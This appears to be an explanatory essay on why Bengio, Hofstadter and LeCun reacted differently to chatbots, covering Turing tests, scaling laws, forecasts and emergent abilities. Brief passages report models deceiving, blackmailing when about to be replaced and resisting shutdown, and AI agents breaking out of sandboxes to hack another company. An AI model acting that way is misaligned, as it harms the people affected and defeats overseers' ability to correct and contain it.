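| 2026 | Person and machine, 15 minutes | GPT-5: 59% | 17% | 41% against GPT-5 |

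In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3.5, the model OpenAI had built ChatGPT on, did slightly worse than ELIZA, even with the best instructions Jones and Bergen tried. It did far better a year later, but they were using a newer version of the model, revised instructions and different judges.

The models' instructions greatly affected the results. In the 2024 experiment, the models were told to act like a young person who used slang, made spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously. GPT-4.5 had similar instructions in 2026, and without them the judges picked it as the human only 36% of the time. The ChatGPT that Bengio used had no such instructions. Jones and Bergen point out that a model with no instructions would fail for trivial reasons, such as saying that it is an AI.

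Whether a model passes the Turing test also depends on the threshold, which Bengio did not specify. People sometimes use fooling judges 30% of the time, because Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that Turing did not make this prediction the criterion for passing. GPT-3.5 fell short of even 30% in 2023, though GPT-4 could beat it.

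GPT-4 still seemed less human than people did in the 2024 experiment, because the judges took real people for human 67% of the time. A 50% threshold doesn't account for this. The three-party test does, because a judge who picks the machine half the time can't tell it from the person. According to Jones and Bergen, judges in earlier three-party tests correctly identified older language models as machines more than 90% of the time.

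Other studies had similar results. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats. Players recognised a bot 60% of the time, so in 2023 the bots fooled many people but fell short of the 50% pass mark. *Cultural Competence in Context* (September 2026) reports a test in Finnish in which the judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder.

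Bengio's remark was premature if he meant the test itself, because GPT-4.5 came out about two years after he first used ChatGPT. His claim about mastery of language was better supported, since a system can write very well and still be recognizable as a machine.

In any case, Bengio would have learned little about system 2 abilities from seeing a chatbot pass the test. In the 2026 study, judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Bengio's expertise may not have made him a good judge, either. People who said they knew more about language models did better in the 2023 experiment, but not in the later ones. None of the three experiments specifically recruited AI experts, though, so he might have done better than the participants.

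### Self-image and a grandchild

Bengio spends much of his essay explaining why he had not worried sooner. He writes that most people want to see themselves as good and their work as valuable. The thought that they may have contributed to something very destructive is painful, so they brush it aside or find comfort in reassuring arguments.

He was blunter in April 2026, in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He said he had been "hiding behind" the belief that dangerous AI was far in the future. He had known about the risk for more than a decade, partly through his student David Krueger, who was very worried about it. But Bengio was working on making AI smarter, and he wanted to feel good about his work. He said money was not the reason. *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) quotes him using the psychologists' term "motivated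 cognition", meaning reasoning biased towards what a person wants to believe.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that reason alone is usually too weak to overcome an emotion like this, an idea he credits to Buddhists. It takes another emotion, which for him was love for his children. *‘Godfather of AI’ Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably* (Pomeroy and Whiting, 2026) describes his change of mind as more emotional than intellectual and quotes him thinking about his one-year-old grandchild: "In 20 years he'll be 21".

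But that thought depends on how soon superhuman AI is expected. The boy was 20 months old in August 2023, according to the essay, so he was born around the end of 2021. Bengio had a grandson for nearly a year before ChatGPT came out, and children for much longer, without changing his research. If superhuman AI is 20 to 100 years away, the boy could be anywhere from 21 to 101 when it arrives, whereas Bengio's new estimate put it squarely in the boy's youth.

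Love seems to have mattered because Bengio had a new belief about AI timelines. It could explain why he changed his research when a colleague with the same belief might have carried on, but not why he came to hold that belief.

Bengio's remarks about self-image also need some caution, because people who have changed their minds easily blame their old view on bias, which makes the new one look better. His old reasons were common among AI researchers and were not silly if human-level AI really was a century away.

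The same bias could now also work in the other direction. Bengio is famous for his warnings and leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in 2025 to make AI safer, so it would be awkward for him to discover that the danger was slight. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, told him that critics accuse people like the two of them of wanting to believe their safety work is important. Bengio replied that he and Wiblin might be wrong and had to answer the other side's arguments one by one. He had already warned in the essay that cognitive biases were most likely still affecting his thinking.

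Bengio does not think precaution requires certainty, however. The essay describes a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard about a nuclear chain reaction, which Fermi gave a 10% chance. Fermi thought the conservative response was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and prepare for it. Bengio sides with Szilard on decisions, although he wants scientists to avoid claims they can't support. By that standard, he could have been right to change his research even if his estimate of 5 to 20 years is quite wrong.

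### His later accounts and present view

Bengio's later accounts keep the same main events but change the emphasis. In the Obsolete interview, a few months after the essay, he attributed his change of mind to "the reality of GPT", which forced him to reassess his projections, and to Russell's argument. Explaining his change of mind to 80,000 Hours in 2026, he said that after ChatGPT he could no longer hide from the danger. Most of that answer was about emotion, and he did not mention GPT-4's reasoning or the missing ingredient. Goldman quotes him as saying that he started to understand the possibility of catastrophic risks roughly three years earlier, though his essay says he had understood Russell's argument in 2019.

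The essay is the best guide to what he inferred, because he wrote it within months of the events and included details that don't improve the story, such as his first impression that ChatGPT was still far from reasoning. He may be franker about his feelings in the later interviews, or he may have found that audiences respond better when he talks about his grandchild than when he talks about system 2.

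He has also cited evidence that did not exist when he changed his mind. According to *The catastrophic risks of AI* (2025), Metacast's listing for a talk he gave, he warned that AI models have already learned to deceive, cheat and preserve themselves. He told Pomeroy and Whiting about experiments in which models that were about to be replaced resorted to blackmail. These results may be good reasons to worry now, but they can't explain why he became alarmed in early 2023.

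Since then he has become more hopeful about one part of the problem. Goldman reports that by January 2026 his optimism had risen "by a big margin", whereas three years earlier he had felt "desperate", with no idea how to fix it. He credits his research on what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would judge how likely statements are to be true and have no goals of its own. It could begin by checking whether actions planned by other AI systems were likely to cause harm.

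As in 2023, Bengio had changed his estimate because of his own unfinished research. Outsiders could not yet check that research, because by April he had still not published the mathematics. Some listeners doubted that such a system could compete with AI built to act.

Because Bengio now sees a way to prevent unintended loss of control, he worries relatively more about people misusing AI. In 80,000 Hours' summary, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), he says a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is probably even more likely than loss of control. He also fears that somebody might deliberately remove an AI's safeguards.

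Bengio considers even a 1% chance that everyone dies unacceptable and wants something like 99.999% assurance that a superintelligent AI will not deceive people. Still, he told 80,000 Hours that things might turn out fine and that he hoped he was wrong.

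## Others who used the same systems: Douglas Hofstadter and Yann LeCun

Using a chatbot was not enough to alarm every expert. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, went from mocking GPT-3 in 2022 to fearing in 2023 that AI would soon eclipse humanity. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had access to the same kind of systems but did not become alarmed.

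LeCun's case rules out the simplest explanation, that any expert who spends time with a good enough chatbot will be frightened by it. But two cases can't establish what caused anyone to change his mind, because Hofstadter and LeCun weren't randomly assigned to use chatbots or avoid them, and they differ in many ways besides their reactions.

### Hofstadter's trick questions

Hofstadter is not a deep learning pioneer. He is best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a Pulitzer Prize-winning book about how a self could arise from a brain made of lifeless parts. He has spent much of his career studying analogy.

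In an essay for the Economist, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* (2022), Hofstadter described questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had put to GPT-3. They asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and GPT-3 answered October 13, 2017. When they asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it answered toast and fruit. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", because GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He thought most users missed this because they asked easy questions, whose answers were already in public text.

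He also wrote that it would be at least decades before a machine knew itself as well as a person does, then asked readers not to hold him to that.

Participants in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *contra hofstadter on gpt 3 nonsense*, objected that GPT-3 answered nonsense questions because it treated every question as deserving an answer. When told to reply "yo be real" to nonsense, it often did. But in one trial it gave the same reply to a sensible question, who President Harding's great-grandparents were, so it may have been flagging questions it couldn't answer. Another participant got better results from the same model by changing its settings.

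One commenter defended Hofstadter by pointing out how much the instruction helps the model. Suppose that without the instruction, the model puts the chance that a question is nonsense at 1 in 10,000. To become 80% confident that a question is nonsense, it needs evidence about 40,000 times as likely to come from a nonsense question as from a sensible one. If the instruction raises the starting chance to 1 in 3, the evidence needs to be only eight times as likely. An odd pairing of words, such as "transported" and "Egypt", might be enough evidence without any understanding of bridges or countries.

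ChatGPT apparently needed no such instruction. Participants in the same discussion reported that it handled Hofstadter's examples correctly, and the forum post *douglas hoftstadter concerned about ai xrisk* reports that GPT-4 got a few of them right. This is a cleaner comparison than Bengio's because people put the same questions to successive models. The model underlying ChatGPT also finished training before the essay was published, so it can't have learned the answers from it, though OpenAI's trainers may have taught it to handle questions of that kind.

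Hofstadter did not say that he panicked after ChatGPT gave him a sensible answer about Egypt.

### His core beliefs collapse

In Amy Jo Kim's June 2023 podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, Hofstadter said it was traumatic "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He thought about it practically all the time. He said AI might or might not destroy people, but it would become as incomprehensible to them as they are to cockroaches. He said this would happen soon, though part of him thought that meant five years, part thought 20, and part had no idea.

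Hofstadter had started programming around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program, and had expected machines to need hundreds of years to get anywhere near the human mind. He blamed the collapse of that belief on a long series of events, and chatbots account for only the last part of it. A computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and other programs later beat some of the best Go players. Then machines got better at translation, at answering difficult questions and even at writing poetry.

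Hofstadter was particularly surprised that signals in language models travel in one direction, from the first layer to the last. He would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a network. Loops are central to his own theory, in which a self arises when a system comes to represent and know itself.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later made a similar observation in *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026). He notes that AI now outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, and that nobody had to build in self-reference to achieve this. A language model does have a kind of loop, because it reads what it has already written before choosing the next word, but Aaronson regards this as ordinary feedback.

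Hofstadter's surprise resembles Bengio's experience with his missing ingredient. The way signals travel through GPT-3 had been public since 2020, but it is a problem for Hofstadter's theory only if the network is thinking, and in 2022 he was sure that GPT-3 had no concepts at all. By June 2023 he felt that chatbots used words consistently enough that he began to credit the words with meaning. He then reasoned that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness.

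He reached this view despite knowing that chatbots make mistakes. He told Kim that he had recently seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false when n is 1. He expected such nonsense to become rarer.

Chatbots clearly mattered to Hofstadter, but his fear of AI was much older. In July 2023 he told David Brooks, a New York Times columnist, that ChatGPT was "jumping through hoops I would never have imagined it could". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who wrote her doctoral thesis on analogy with him, reports in a 2019 book that he told a group of Google engineers in May 2014 that he was terrified. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and he admitted to the engineers that he had been "dead wrong". A program that composed in the style of Chopin had upset him more, especially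 after many of the music teachers in one audience mistook its work for Chopin's. Talking to Mitchell afterwards, he worried that AI would leave people "in the dust", a phrase he used again in 2023.

Hofstadter also reinterpreted old evidence. He once wrote that the chess computer's victory merely showed that chess was more mechanical than people had realised, but by 2023 he was citing it as one of the events that had brought down his beliefs.

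In 2014 Hofstadter was still very sceptical that superhuman AI would arrive soon, but by 2023 he no longer was. He had long dreaded such AI, and the most plausible reading is that chatbots led him to expect it sooner.

Hofstadter had also seen an interview in which Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work. Hofstadter isn't a fully independent witness, because Hinton's alarm may have added to his own.

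### His complaints about chatbot prose

Hofstadter still did not admire what chatbots write. Soon after the interview with Kim, he published an essay in The Atlantic about a piece in which GPT-4, writing in his voice, explained why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) quotes him calling the piece "a travesty from top to bottom". In another passage, quoted in *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023), he calls such models "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because he thinks they are flooding the world with fakery. He worries in the essay that people will trust systems that have no knowledge of the world outside text, and lose their sense of what is true.

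Read alone, Hofstadter's essay might suggest that he considered GPT-4 a fraud, and the interview might suggest that he considered it a rival. These views are compatible, because GPT-4 could be a poor imitator of one particular author in 2023 and still belong to a line of systems that will soon surpass people. The fakery is already a danger, but AI will surpass people only with further progress.

A later letter from Hofstadter is harder to reconcile with the interview. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, published it in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*. Hofstadter was answering a reader who believed that chatbots had become conscious. He had received dozens of similar emails, and found the chatbot writing in them glib and empty, with nothing that resembled "genuine thinking". He warned the reader about the Eliza effect, the tendency to credit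 a program with understanding because of the words it produces. The effect is named after ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot that Jones and Bergen used in their Turing tests.

In 2023, by contrast, Hofstadter had told Kim that something in ChatGPT and GPT-4 seemed to merit the word "I". He may have become less convinced of this by the time he wrote the letter, or he may have been reacting to an especially bad kind of writing, in which chatbots announce their own awakening. He doesn't mention timelines or danger in the letter, so it isn't a retraction of his fear.

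### Why fluent text did not impress LeCun

Experts drew opposite conclusions from the same model even before ChatGPT. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, describes email exchanges about GPT-3 in which Hofstadter, Marcus, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were more impressed by its blunders, while Aaronson and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

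In January 2023, ZDNet reported LeCun as saying that ChatGPT was "not particularly innovative" in its underlying techniques, though nicely put together, and that other companies had similar technology. Hinton told On the Media much the same thing that month, but the two disagreed about what ChatGPT's writing implied. Hinton took its joke about socks and their manufacturer as a sign of understanding, whereas LeCun thinks a system can write well about the world while understanding very little of it.

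LeCun's main argument is that most of what people know was never written down. A toddler learns from watching and pushing cups that they fall when pushed off a table. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in roughly 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, or about 50 times as much data as the text used to train the largest language models of the time. He based this on about 16,000 waking hours and optic nerves that carry about 20 million bytes a second.

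If that is right, the child has received more data than the chatbot, which changes the argument about children that Hinton had to answer. One weakness in the comparison is that what a child sees usually changes little from one second to the next. Blind children also learn to talk and reason without any visual data, although they can still experiment with objects, such as by pushing cups off tables.

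LeCun had a more mathematical argument in his talks in 2023. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irreversibly off course, an answer n tokens long stays on course with probability

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, the formula gives an answer of 100 tokens a 37% chance of being right and one of 1,000 tokens a 0.004% chance, so long chains of reasoning would almost always fail. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, but a writer who notices a mistake can go back and fix it.

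Mathematics has since put LeCun's formula to a severe test. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof took up 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If each line had even a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error and nobody could correct any, the whole proof would have about a 1 in 24 million chance of being right. But a checker can reject a bad step, and the model can then try again. LeCun's formula therefore doesn't limit what people can do with a language model when they have a reliable way to catch its errors, though for most questions outside mathematics and software they have no check as reliable.

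### LeCun's position in late 2026

At an event in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that outside mathematics and software development, AI only replayed accumulated human knowledge, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said it did not understand the real world well enough, and that robots would need a completely new kind of AI that predicts what to do next, as people do. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI.

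He made the exception more than a month before Alpöge announced the proof, so the proof doesn't contradict him. But it shows how large the exception is, because there was no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to replay. Marcus defends a similar scepticism in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). He calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge guided the work extensively, and denies that it means general intelligence has arrived. Marcus makes a fair point about how independently Claude worked, but Claude could still have contributed new mathematics under Alpöge's guidance.

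LeCun's best defence is probably that mathematics and software are special because computers can check the answers, so a model can practise endlessly with reliable marking. Computers can't mark a robot's attempts to tidy a kitchen as easily. On this view, progress in mathematics is weak evidence of how well AI will handle the physical world. If models begin to do original work in fields where checking is slow and expensive, this defence will be much harder to maintain.

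### Can capable systems be made safe?

LeCun is just as calm about danger. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he told Forlini (2026) that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He wasn't troubled either by a string of incidents with rogue AI agents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked, and he blamed their "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them.

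In Seoul he added that developers can train language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also said AI advances gradually, in many fields, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and take over.

The comparison with jets depends on that last claim. Engineers made aircraft safe partly by investigating crashes and fixing what had gone wrong, which works as long as people survive each failure and have time to learn from it. The Hugging Face incident fits LeCun's picture, because people can build better sandboxes after a leak. Hinton and Bengio fear a system so capable that people couldn't undo its first serious failure. We can learn little from past leaks about whether such a system will come, and even less from talking to a chatbot.

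The fact that the agents did what they were asked is also not very reassuring, because the coffee robot in Russell's argument is doing what it was asked when it resists being switched off. LeCun and Russell could agree on why an agent misbehaves, but they disagree about whether engineers can reliably give it better goals and stronger constraints.

LeCun is closer to Bengio on what current AI lacks. Bengio's 2023 list of missing abilities included a world model, and LeCun says the lack of one separates today's AI from human intelligence. But the prospect of somebody finding the missing pieces frightened Bengio, whereas LeCun is trying to build a world model himself. So the limits of language models can't be LeCun's only reason for calm. He must also believe that people will be able to control whatever replaces them.

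Chatbots could unsettle Bengio and not LeCun partly because an impressive one could undermine Bengio's belief that human-level AI was far away, but not LeCun's confidence in engineering.

LeCun also has a stake in this dispute. In 2023 he worked for Meta, which was building language models, and by June 2026 he was raising $1 billion for his rival approach, according to Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*. He would find it awkward if language models turned out to be enough. He questions his opponents' motives too, telling Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". Everyone in this dispute has something to lose by being wrong, so examining their motives doesn't help much in deciding who is right.

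### Similar exposure, different expectations

The four men had different ideas of what AI would need before it could match people.

| Person | What he thought AI would need | Did chatbots seem to contradict this? | Publicly alarmed in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Much larger networks and some new ideas | Yes | Yes |
| Bengio | New methods for deliberate reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Hofstadter | Loops and brain-like complexity | Yes | Yes |
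| LeCun | Learning from the physical world | No | No |

This suggests that a chatbot alarms people when it does something their theory ruled out. LeCun could watch ChatGPT write a good essay without changing his mind, because his theory was about everyday physical things like cups and kitchens.

But it is easy to find a pattern in four cases once you know how they turned out. LeCun was also the only one of the four who worked for a technology company throughout 2023, and someone could base an explanation on that instead.

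Mitchell does not fit either explanation well. She is an academic, and had heard Hofstadter's fears firsthand for years. At the time of the 2014 meeting she thought human-level AI was more than a century away, so chatbots could have shortened her timeline at least as much as Bengio's. Yet at a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, she and LeCun argued that AI did not pose an existential threat, opposing Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark.

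## What published trends had predicted by the end of 2022

By December 2022, a researcher who had never used a chatbot could have read some of the evidence that unsettled Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter. Publications showed how quickly language models were improving and how badly a group of professional forecasters had underestimated them. But it was much harder to predict from these publications what the next model would be able to do.

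### A formula for prediction error

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

OpenAI researchers published scaling laws for this loss in 2020. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, corrected them after training more than 400 models at DeepMind. Their formula is

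L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of tokens in its training data.
- E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. They estimated it at 1.69.
- A and α describe how much loss comes from the model's limited size and how quickly this shrinks as the model grows. Their values are 406.4 and 0.34.
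- B and β do the same for limited data. Their values are 410.7 and 0.28.

DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(2.8 × 10¹¹)⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/(3 × 10¹¹)⁰·²⁸ ≈ 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from having too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of the size, trained on about four times the data, would have done better with the same computing power. They then built that model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and for which the formula gives a loss of 1.937. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, where it scored 67.5% against Gopher's 60%.

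The two losses look almost the same, corresponding to a typical probability for the correct token of 13.6% for Gopher and 14.4% for Chinchilla. Nobody could have predicted from those figures alone that the exam score would rise by more than seven points.

The constants were also slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours of the dots in one of the paper's charts and found that the published formula fitted them badly. This was partly due to rounding, but the fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of the original researchers confirmed. With the corrected constants, the losses are about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so the improvement is less than half as large. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula also becomes less accurate when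 extrapolated to models that use much more computing power than those it was fitted to.

A reader in 2022 could be confident that bigger models trained on more data would predict text better, but couldn't be sure exactly how much better. To predict what the models would be able to do, the reader also needed to know how loss, the measure of error in predicting text, related to test scores.

### Finnveden's extrapolation

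Lukas Finnveden had tried to supply that link in a 2020 blog post, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. He sorted the tests that Brown and colleagues had given GPT-3 and its smaller versions into 11 categories, and put the results on a common scale, on which random guessing scores 0 and the best achievable result scores 1:

(score − guessing score) / (best score − guessing score)

On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, random guessing gets 25% on average. If the best achievable score is 95%, a model that gets 60% is halfway between guessing and the best achievable score.

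Finnveden then plotted these results against each model's loss and extended the trend, using both straight lines and S-shaped curves that flatten as they approach the maximum. He used OpenAI's scaling laws to estimate how much computing power each further reduction in loss would take. He preferred the S-curves as a best guess, but thought they were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic.

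GPT-3 performed about as well as results from smaller models had suggested. Finnveden estimated that near-perfect scores would require at least 1,000 times more computing power, which would have cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought that if developers simply kept scaling up, they would more likely than not reach them with 100,000 to a million times more. He expected better methods and cheaper hardware to bring the price down.

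Three categories did not fit a straight line. On arithmetic and unscrambling words, performance stayed flat across the smaller models, then rose very fast across the larger ones. Finnveden thought this was because both tasks are narrow, so a model that learns the trick can apply it almost every time. On ANLI, a set of questions that people had written to fool language models, only the largest GPT-3 model had begun to improve, and only slightly.

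Finnveden checked the curves against PaLM's results when Google published them in April 2022. *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* reports that PaLM was above the trend on SuperGLUE (a well-known set of language tests), on trend for common sense and reading, and below it on answering factual questions and completing passages. The average was "amusingly right-on-trend", but Finnveden warned against giving this much weight because his way of averaging the categories was arbitrary. He added that an on-trend result was slightly disappointing, because methods should have improved in two years.

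PaLM, the model whose joke explanations shocked Hinton, did about as well on ordinary tests as someone could have predicted from GPT-3 more than a year earlier. We can't tell from the scores whether Hinton was seeing an ability that these tests didn't measure or hadn't expected the trend to continue.

In May 2023 Finnveden added GPT-4, with curves based on GPT-3 and PaLM.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4 compared with the trend |
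|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science questions | Above |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday event | As expected |
| WinoGrande | Working out whom or what a pronoun refers to | Below |
| DROP | Reading a passage and doing arithmetic with it | Below |

On average GPT-4 was on trend, but this is very limited evidence. Finnveden had used more than 20 benchmarks before, but OpenAI reported comparable scores for only these four. Models were already close to the maximum on them, which left little room for GPT-4 to stand out. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it used for GPT-4, so Finnveden relied on an outside estimate. If the true figure was much lower, GPT-4 was better than the trend.

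Bengio thought GPT-4's progress in deliberate reasoning was obvious. Of the four tests, DROP probably comes closest to measuring that, and GPT-4 did worse on it than expected. One test is weak evidence, but it gives no sign of a leap beyond what a careful reader of the earlier results would have expected.

The extrapolated score also depended on the amount of computing power used, so someone using the extrapolation in 2022 to predict GPT-4 would have had to guess how much OpenAI was going to spend and when.

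### Forecasters who expected too little

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, started a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MMLU, two tests of computer vision, and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best score at the time was 6.9%.

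| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Besides single numbers, the forecasters gave ranges they were 90% sure of, and the results on both MATH and MMLU fell outside those ranges. They had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025. By March 2022, as Hoffmann and colleagues noted, Chinchilla had already scored higher on MMLU than the 63.4% forecast for June 2023.

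The forecasters were somewhat unlucky, because the 50.3% on MATH came out on the day their forecasts were due. The prizes were small, and the contest's website limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026 without those limits. The group gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% by then. Steinhardt thought even the contest's forecasts were bold when he first saw them, and suspected that most machine learning researchers would have guessed lower.

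Finnveden's curves held up well while these forecasters did badly, but the forecasters had a harder job because a forecast for a date depends on how much companies will spend and what new techniques they will find. MATH was especially hard to predict because models had barely begun to make progress on it. As Finnveden had warned, it is hard to predict from the flat early part of an S-curve when the steep part will begin.

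New techniques probably mattered too. The scores available in 2021 came from models that answered without first writing out the steps. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write those steps before its answer, became popular soon afterwards. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) report in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that on mathematical word problems it beat ordinary prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters, so someone extrapolating from smaller models would have expected it not to help.

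Steinhardt published the results that summer, several months before ChatGPT. Anyone who had shared the forecasters' expectations had good reason to shorten their timeline then, but many researchers apparently didn't. *Emergence* (2025) reports that ChatGPT surprised people working in AI as well as the public, and seemed to have abilities that some of them had thought were a decade away or impossible.

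### From a score to an ability

The loss is an average over every kind of text, so it can fall smoothly while a particular ability changes abruptly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) makes this point and notes that any one task is a tiny part of what a model does.

Suppose an ability affects one token in 100,000, and a new model that has it gives those tokens a probability of 90% instead of 1%. The model's loss on those tokens falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.000045. By the original formula, the difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla is more than 1,000 times as large. Somebody watching the average loss would therefore miss an ability that a user who happened to try the right question would notice at once.

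The blogger Gwern gave a similar explanation in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in mid-2022. Learning facts reduces a model's loss a lot, whereas reasoning correctly only occasionally helps it predict the next token. A model will therefore memorise an enormous number of facts before learning to reason becomes worthwhile.

Benchmarks are more specific than the loss, but someone has to think of an ability before writing a test for it. The tests Finnveden used covered translation, general knowledge, reading and a few other skills. He did not think any score on them would be much direct evidence that a model could make long-term plans, understand a particular person deeply or come up with new scientific ideas. He also warned that models often do well on a benchmark by picking up accidental patterns in the questions, so a high score does not show that a model reasons as people do.

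Finnveden, who drew the trend lines, nevertheless wrote in 2020 that GPT-3 seemed more impressive than its benchmark scores. Judging by what GPT-3 could do, he thought the trend lines left something out.

Gwern had been arguing for years that scaling would work. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he admits that GPT-3's gains had surprised most people, including him, but by 2022 he was confident that "the curves have not bent". He expected models of PaLM's size, properly trained, to have new abilities. Although he trusted the trends more than almost anybody, he thought people might not find out what these abilities were, because so few would be able to play around with the models and stumble on them. That is a good argument for the value of using the models first-hand.

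He had predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let people use their models directly, and he later called this his most important mistake.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which models did no better than chance until they passed a certain size, and then did much better. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. For example, GPT-3's accuracy at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers stayed close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters.

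One of their examples is directly relevant to Bengio's missing ingredient. In a test called Word in Context, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3's design might be responsible and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, which was about three times as large and had no such redesign, later beat chance. This was only one test, but the published result gave evidence, months before Bengio tried ChatGPT, that scale could achieve something experts had thought might need a new design.

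In April 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit sum and gets each digit right independently with probability p. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. The model improves steadily at digits, but a researcher who gives no credit for partly correct answers sees almost no correct answers and then a jump. LeCun's argument about long answers uses the same arithmetic.

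Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the jumps became smooth curves. With more test questions, even the small models scored slightly better than chance. They also looked at emergent abilities that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of those abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, which gave no credit for a near miss. They also produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by scoring the results more harshly.

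Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this when they found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved in small models while the marks stayed near chance. But they could not use the loss to predict when the marks would start to rise, and they thought harsh marking was at best an incomplete explanation.

Researchers still disagree about whether sudden jumps in ability come from how the tests are scored. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's review, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that gentler scoring removes some jumps but not others. For instance, when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the results can fall into two groups instead of spreading around an average. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models on several continuous measures,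 so harsh scoring can't explain them.

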